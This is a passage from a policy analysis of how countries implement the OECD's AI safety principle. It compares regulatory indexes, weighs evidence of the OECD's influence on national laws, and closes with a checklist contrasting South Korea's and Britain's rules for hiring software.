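The index has areas for the five recommendations to governments, Principles 2.1 to 2.5, but none for the five values-based principles, so it gives no score for Principle 1.4. An indicator under governance may touch on safety rules, but readers cannot tell from a country's overall result whether anyone must keep the triage tool robust. The index also leaves out adherents that are not OECD members, such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

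Composite scores can also hide a weak area behind strong ones. Suppose two countries are scored out of 100 in each of the five areas, weighted equally. One scores 90 in four areas and 10 in governance, for an average of 74. The other scores 70 in every area and ranks lower. A minister in the first country could present the 74 as proof that it was implementing the OECD's Recommendation well.

The OECD has a reasonable case for tracking research spending and training places, which are easier to compare than the safety of thousands of products. But it could at least record whether a country requires tests before release, whether a regulator can order a system off the market, and how many such orders it has issued. It would have to treat incident reports more carefully, because a country with good reporting rules may record more incidents than one where hospitals don't report them.

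### Measures from outside the OECD

Several well-known indexes, including Oxford Insights' index of AI readiness and the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, measure how prepared countries are for AI rather than whether they have met this commitment. A country can be well prepared to use AI in its hospitals without having decided how safe the software must be. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) reviews the designs of these two and other main indexes.

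*AGILE Index 2025* (2025) is closer to the subject because it evaluates governance. It covers 40 countries at different income levels, up from 14 in the first edition, and uses 43 indicators in 17 dimensions. The evidence includes policy documents, governance practices, research output and exposure to risk. This gives a broader picture than the OECD's index, and it includes countries that the OECD's leaves out. But it is still a composite index, so a country's score could rise just because its researchers published more papers.

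Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a commercial website's ranking of 178 countries, has the widest coverage of legislation. It awards up to 14 points for the contents of a country's laws, such as one point for distinguishing levels of risk and another for labelling deepfakes. Vietnam and South Korea both score 10. Anyone can check a score against the law, but the score depends on what the law contains, so a country gets the same point for giving a ministry regulatory powers whether or not the ministry uses them. South Korea, for instance, has its 10 points while its law is still in a grace period.

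*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) may be the most informative comparison for Principle 1.4. It records the instrument with the most legal force in each jurisdiction across four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibitions and monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. It gives no overall score. Only the EU has binding rules that apply to AI in general in all four areas. Japan and Kenya cover every area without any hard law, Chile and Nigeria have only proposals, and South Africa has nothing in any of the four.

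This design prevents a guideline from being mistaken for a statute. But it covers only general-purpose AI, so a country with strict rules for medical software would get no credit for them. The EU's full score is also little evidence of how well the triage tool is regulated, because the AI Act's duties for that tool have not begun.

Broader categories can mislead more. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) sorts 14 jurisdictions by type of law. Four have "adopted or proposed" comprehensive legislation, five have binding AI duties in other laws, four rely on voluntary schemes, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law. A company that wants to know where regulation is heading can use the first group as it is, but someone judging implementation has to separate adopted laws from proposed ones, because proposed laws are not yet in force.

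### Whether the OECD caused the rules

A country may have a rule that matches Principle 1.4 but that it would have adopted without the OECD. Evidence of the OECD's influence would include citations of the principles, borrowed wording, and changes that came after the OECD acted.

National strategies and guidance often cite the OECD principles. The OECD reported that Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye used the principles in their national AI strategies, and that Israel's and Britain's cross-sector principles reflect them. But officials may draft a text for domestic reasons and add a reference to the OECD at the end as a courtesy. The Canadian government's companion document to its failed AI bill acknowledged alignment with the EU's proposal and NIST's framework as well as the OECD's principles.

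Borrowed definitions are better evidence because their wording can be distinctive. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both drew on the definition of an AI system that the OECD revised in November 2023. White & Case point out that the EU's version is not identical. Britain, China, Israel and Japan have no comprehensive definition. Digital Watch's *Overview of AI policy in 10 jurisdictions* reports that Brazil's bill uses the OECD's definition but is inspired by the EU AI Act. The OECD may therefore have influenced Brazil both directly and through the EU.

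A shared definition affects which systems a law covers, but it does not show where the duty to make them robust came from. In the EU, the timing suggests that the duty did not come from the OECD. The EU's expert group listed "technical robustness and safety" among its requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Recommendation. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a stop procedure for high-risk systems. The OECD added override and decommissioning to Principle 1.4 three years later, so it may have been following its members on that point.

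China's early binding rules are another reason for caution. China introduced them without adhering to the OECD principles, so adherence is not necessary for such rules, although China did accept the G20's version of the principles.

A stronger test would compare countries that joined at different times. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, so a researcher could compare its drafts and rules from before and after that date with those of a similar country that did not join. But a government that joins may already have been planning to regulate AI. Drafting records would help, especially if a safety duty was missing from early drafts and officials later cited Principle 1.4 as the reason for adding it.

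Adherents told the OECD that the principles had helped them shape national policy and align it with other countries'. White & Case are more sceptical, writing that international principles encourage consistency but do not seem to have achieved it in practice. Both could be right, since there is good evidence that the OECD influenced vocabulary but little that it led governments to create particular duties. Britain's white paper, for example, echoes Principle 1.4 without creating a duty.

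### Why implementation is so uneven

Some adherents themselves gave a lack of regulatory capacity as the explanation. It accounts for some delays, even in rich countries. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that many EU member states were late in setting up enforcement authorities and that co-ordination between national and European bodies remained unclear. But capacity is a poor predictor of which governments choose binding law. Japan has far more money and technical expertise than Kenya, yet neither has any hard law in the four areas of the August 2026 comparison.

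Missing standards explain the EU's timetable better than they explain other governments' timetables. The EU cited them when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. South Korea and China brought their laws into effect without waiting for the European standards bodies, and Britain's decision not to legislate in 2023 did not depend on whether a test method for neural networks existed.

The EU needs those standards partly because of its legal tradition. According to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*, legislators saw AI as a technology inside products such as toys, cars and medical devices, and this deeply influenced the structure of the AI Act. EU product law typically sets broad requirements and leaves the details to standards. The United States instead relies on existing agencies and state attorneys general, and Britain relies on its sector regulators. Tradition seems to shape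 a law's form more than its strictness, but it doesn't fully determine the form, since Canada shares much of Britain's legal tradition and still tried to pass a general AI statute.

Industrial policy is the explanation that best fits the recent changes. Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness made the cost of regulation a central political issue in the EU, and the EU cited companies' costs when it delayed the high-risk rules. South Korea deferred its fines, Japan wrote a law to promote AI, and the US federal government has discouraged state rules. Governments also watch each other. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, describes how one country's intervention can lead others to adapt their own laws, while companies change their strategies to avoid the rules.

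This motive is hard to separate from the problem of late standards, because the EU gave both as reasons for the same delay. If the main standards are ready in 2027 and the EU delays its high-risk duties again, late standards will no longer be a good explanation.

### A checklist for judging a country

A reviewer needs to ask whom a law binds and for which product, because the word "binding" can mislead even when it is accurate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the status and limits of each instrument it covers. It notes that the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is a binding statute but sets up federal research programmes, not a general regime for private companies.

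Judging a country requires evidence of enforcement as well as evidence that laws exist. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) surveys both in the EU, Britain, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States, chosen because they had introduced the most AI laws, and in South Korea. That selection is sensible for a survey of laws, but it could miss a country whose medical regulator enforces AI safety under an older statute.

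The checklist below distinguishes between a written policy, a duty that has taken effect, and a duty that is being enforced. It applies its questions to software that ranks job applicants in South Korea, which has a general AI statute, and in Britain, which does not.

| Stage | Question | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on paper | Has the government called for robust, secure and safe AI? | Yes, in its AI strategy | Yes, in the 2023 white paper |
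| Duty in force | Does an AI law bind companies today? | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
| Duty in force | Does its safety duty cover this product? | Apparently not; the law lists hiring, but the government reads "high-impact" narrowly | No such duty exists |
| Duty enforced | Can an authority inspect and penalise a company now? | Mostly not under the AI law before 2027, except after serious harm | Only under other laws, such as data protection |
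| Duty enforced | Has an authority made a company fix an unsafe system? | Unlikely under the AI law while the grace period lasts | Not under the principles, which bind nobody directly |

South Korea has gone further than Britain, but for this product both still have only a policy on paper. The answers would differ for a triage tool that counts as a medical device, because device regulators in both countries already have powers over it. A single national verdict would hide that difference, so a reviewer should repeat the exercise for several products, including at least one that no sector regulator supervises.

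Enforcement is the hardest part to judge from public records. An absence of fines could mean that companies comply, that the regulator settles problems privately, or that nobody has checked. Regulators could clear this up by publishing how many AI systems they inspected, how many failed, and how many of those the companies fixed or withdrew.

The two governments would also need different remedies. South Korea could end its grace period and interpret "high-impact" more broadly without passing another law. The British government would have to ask Parliament to create a new duty, or find an existing regulator with the power and staff to check hiring software before employers rely on it.
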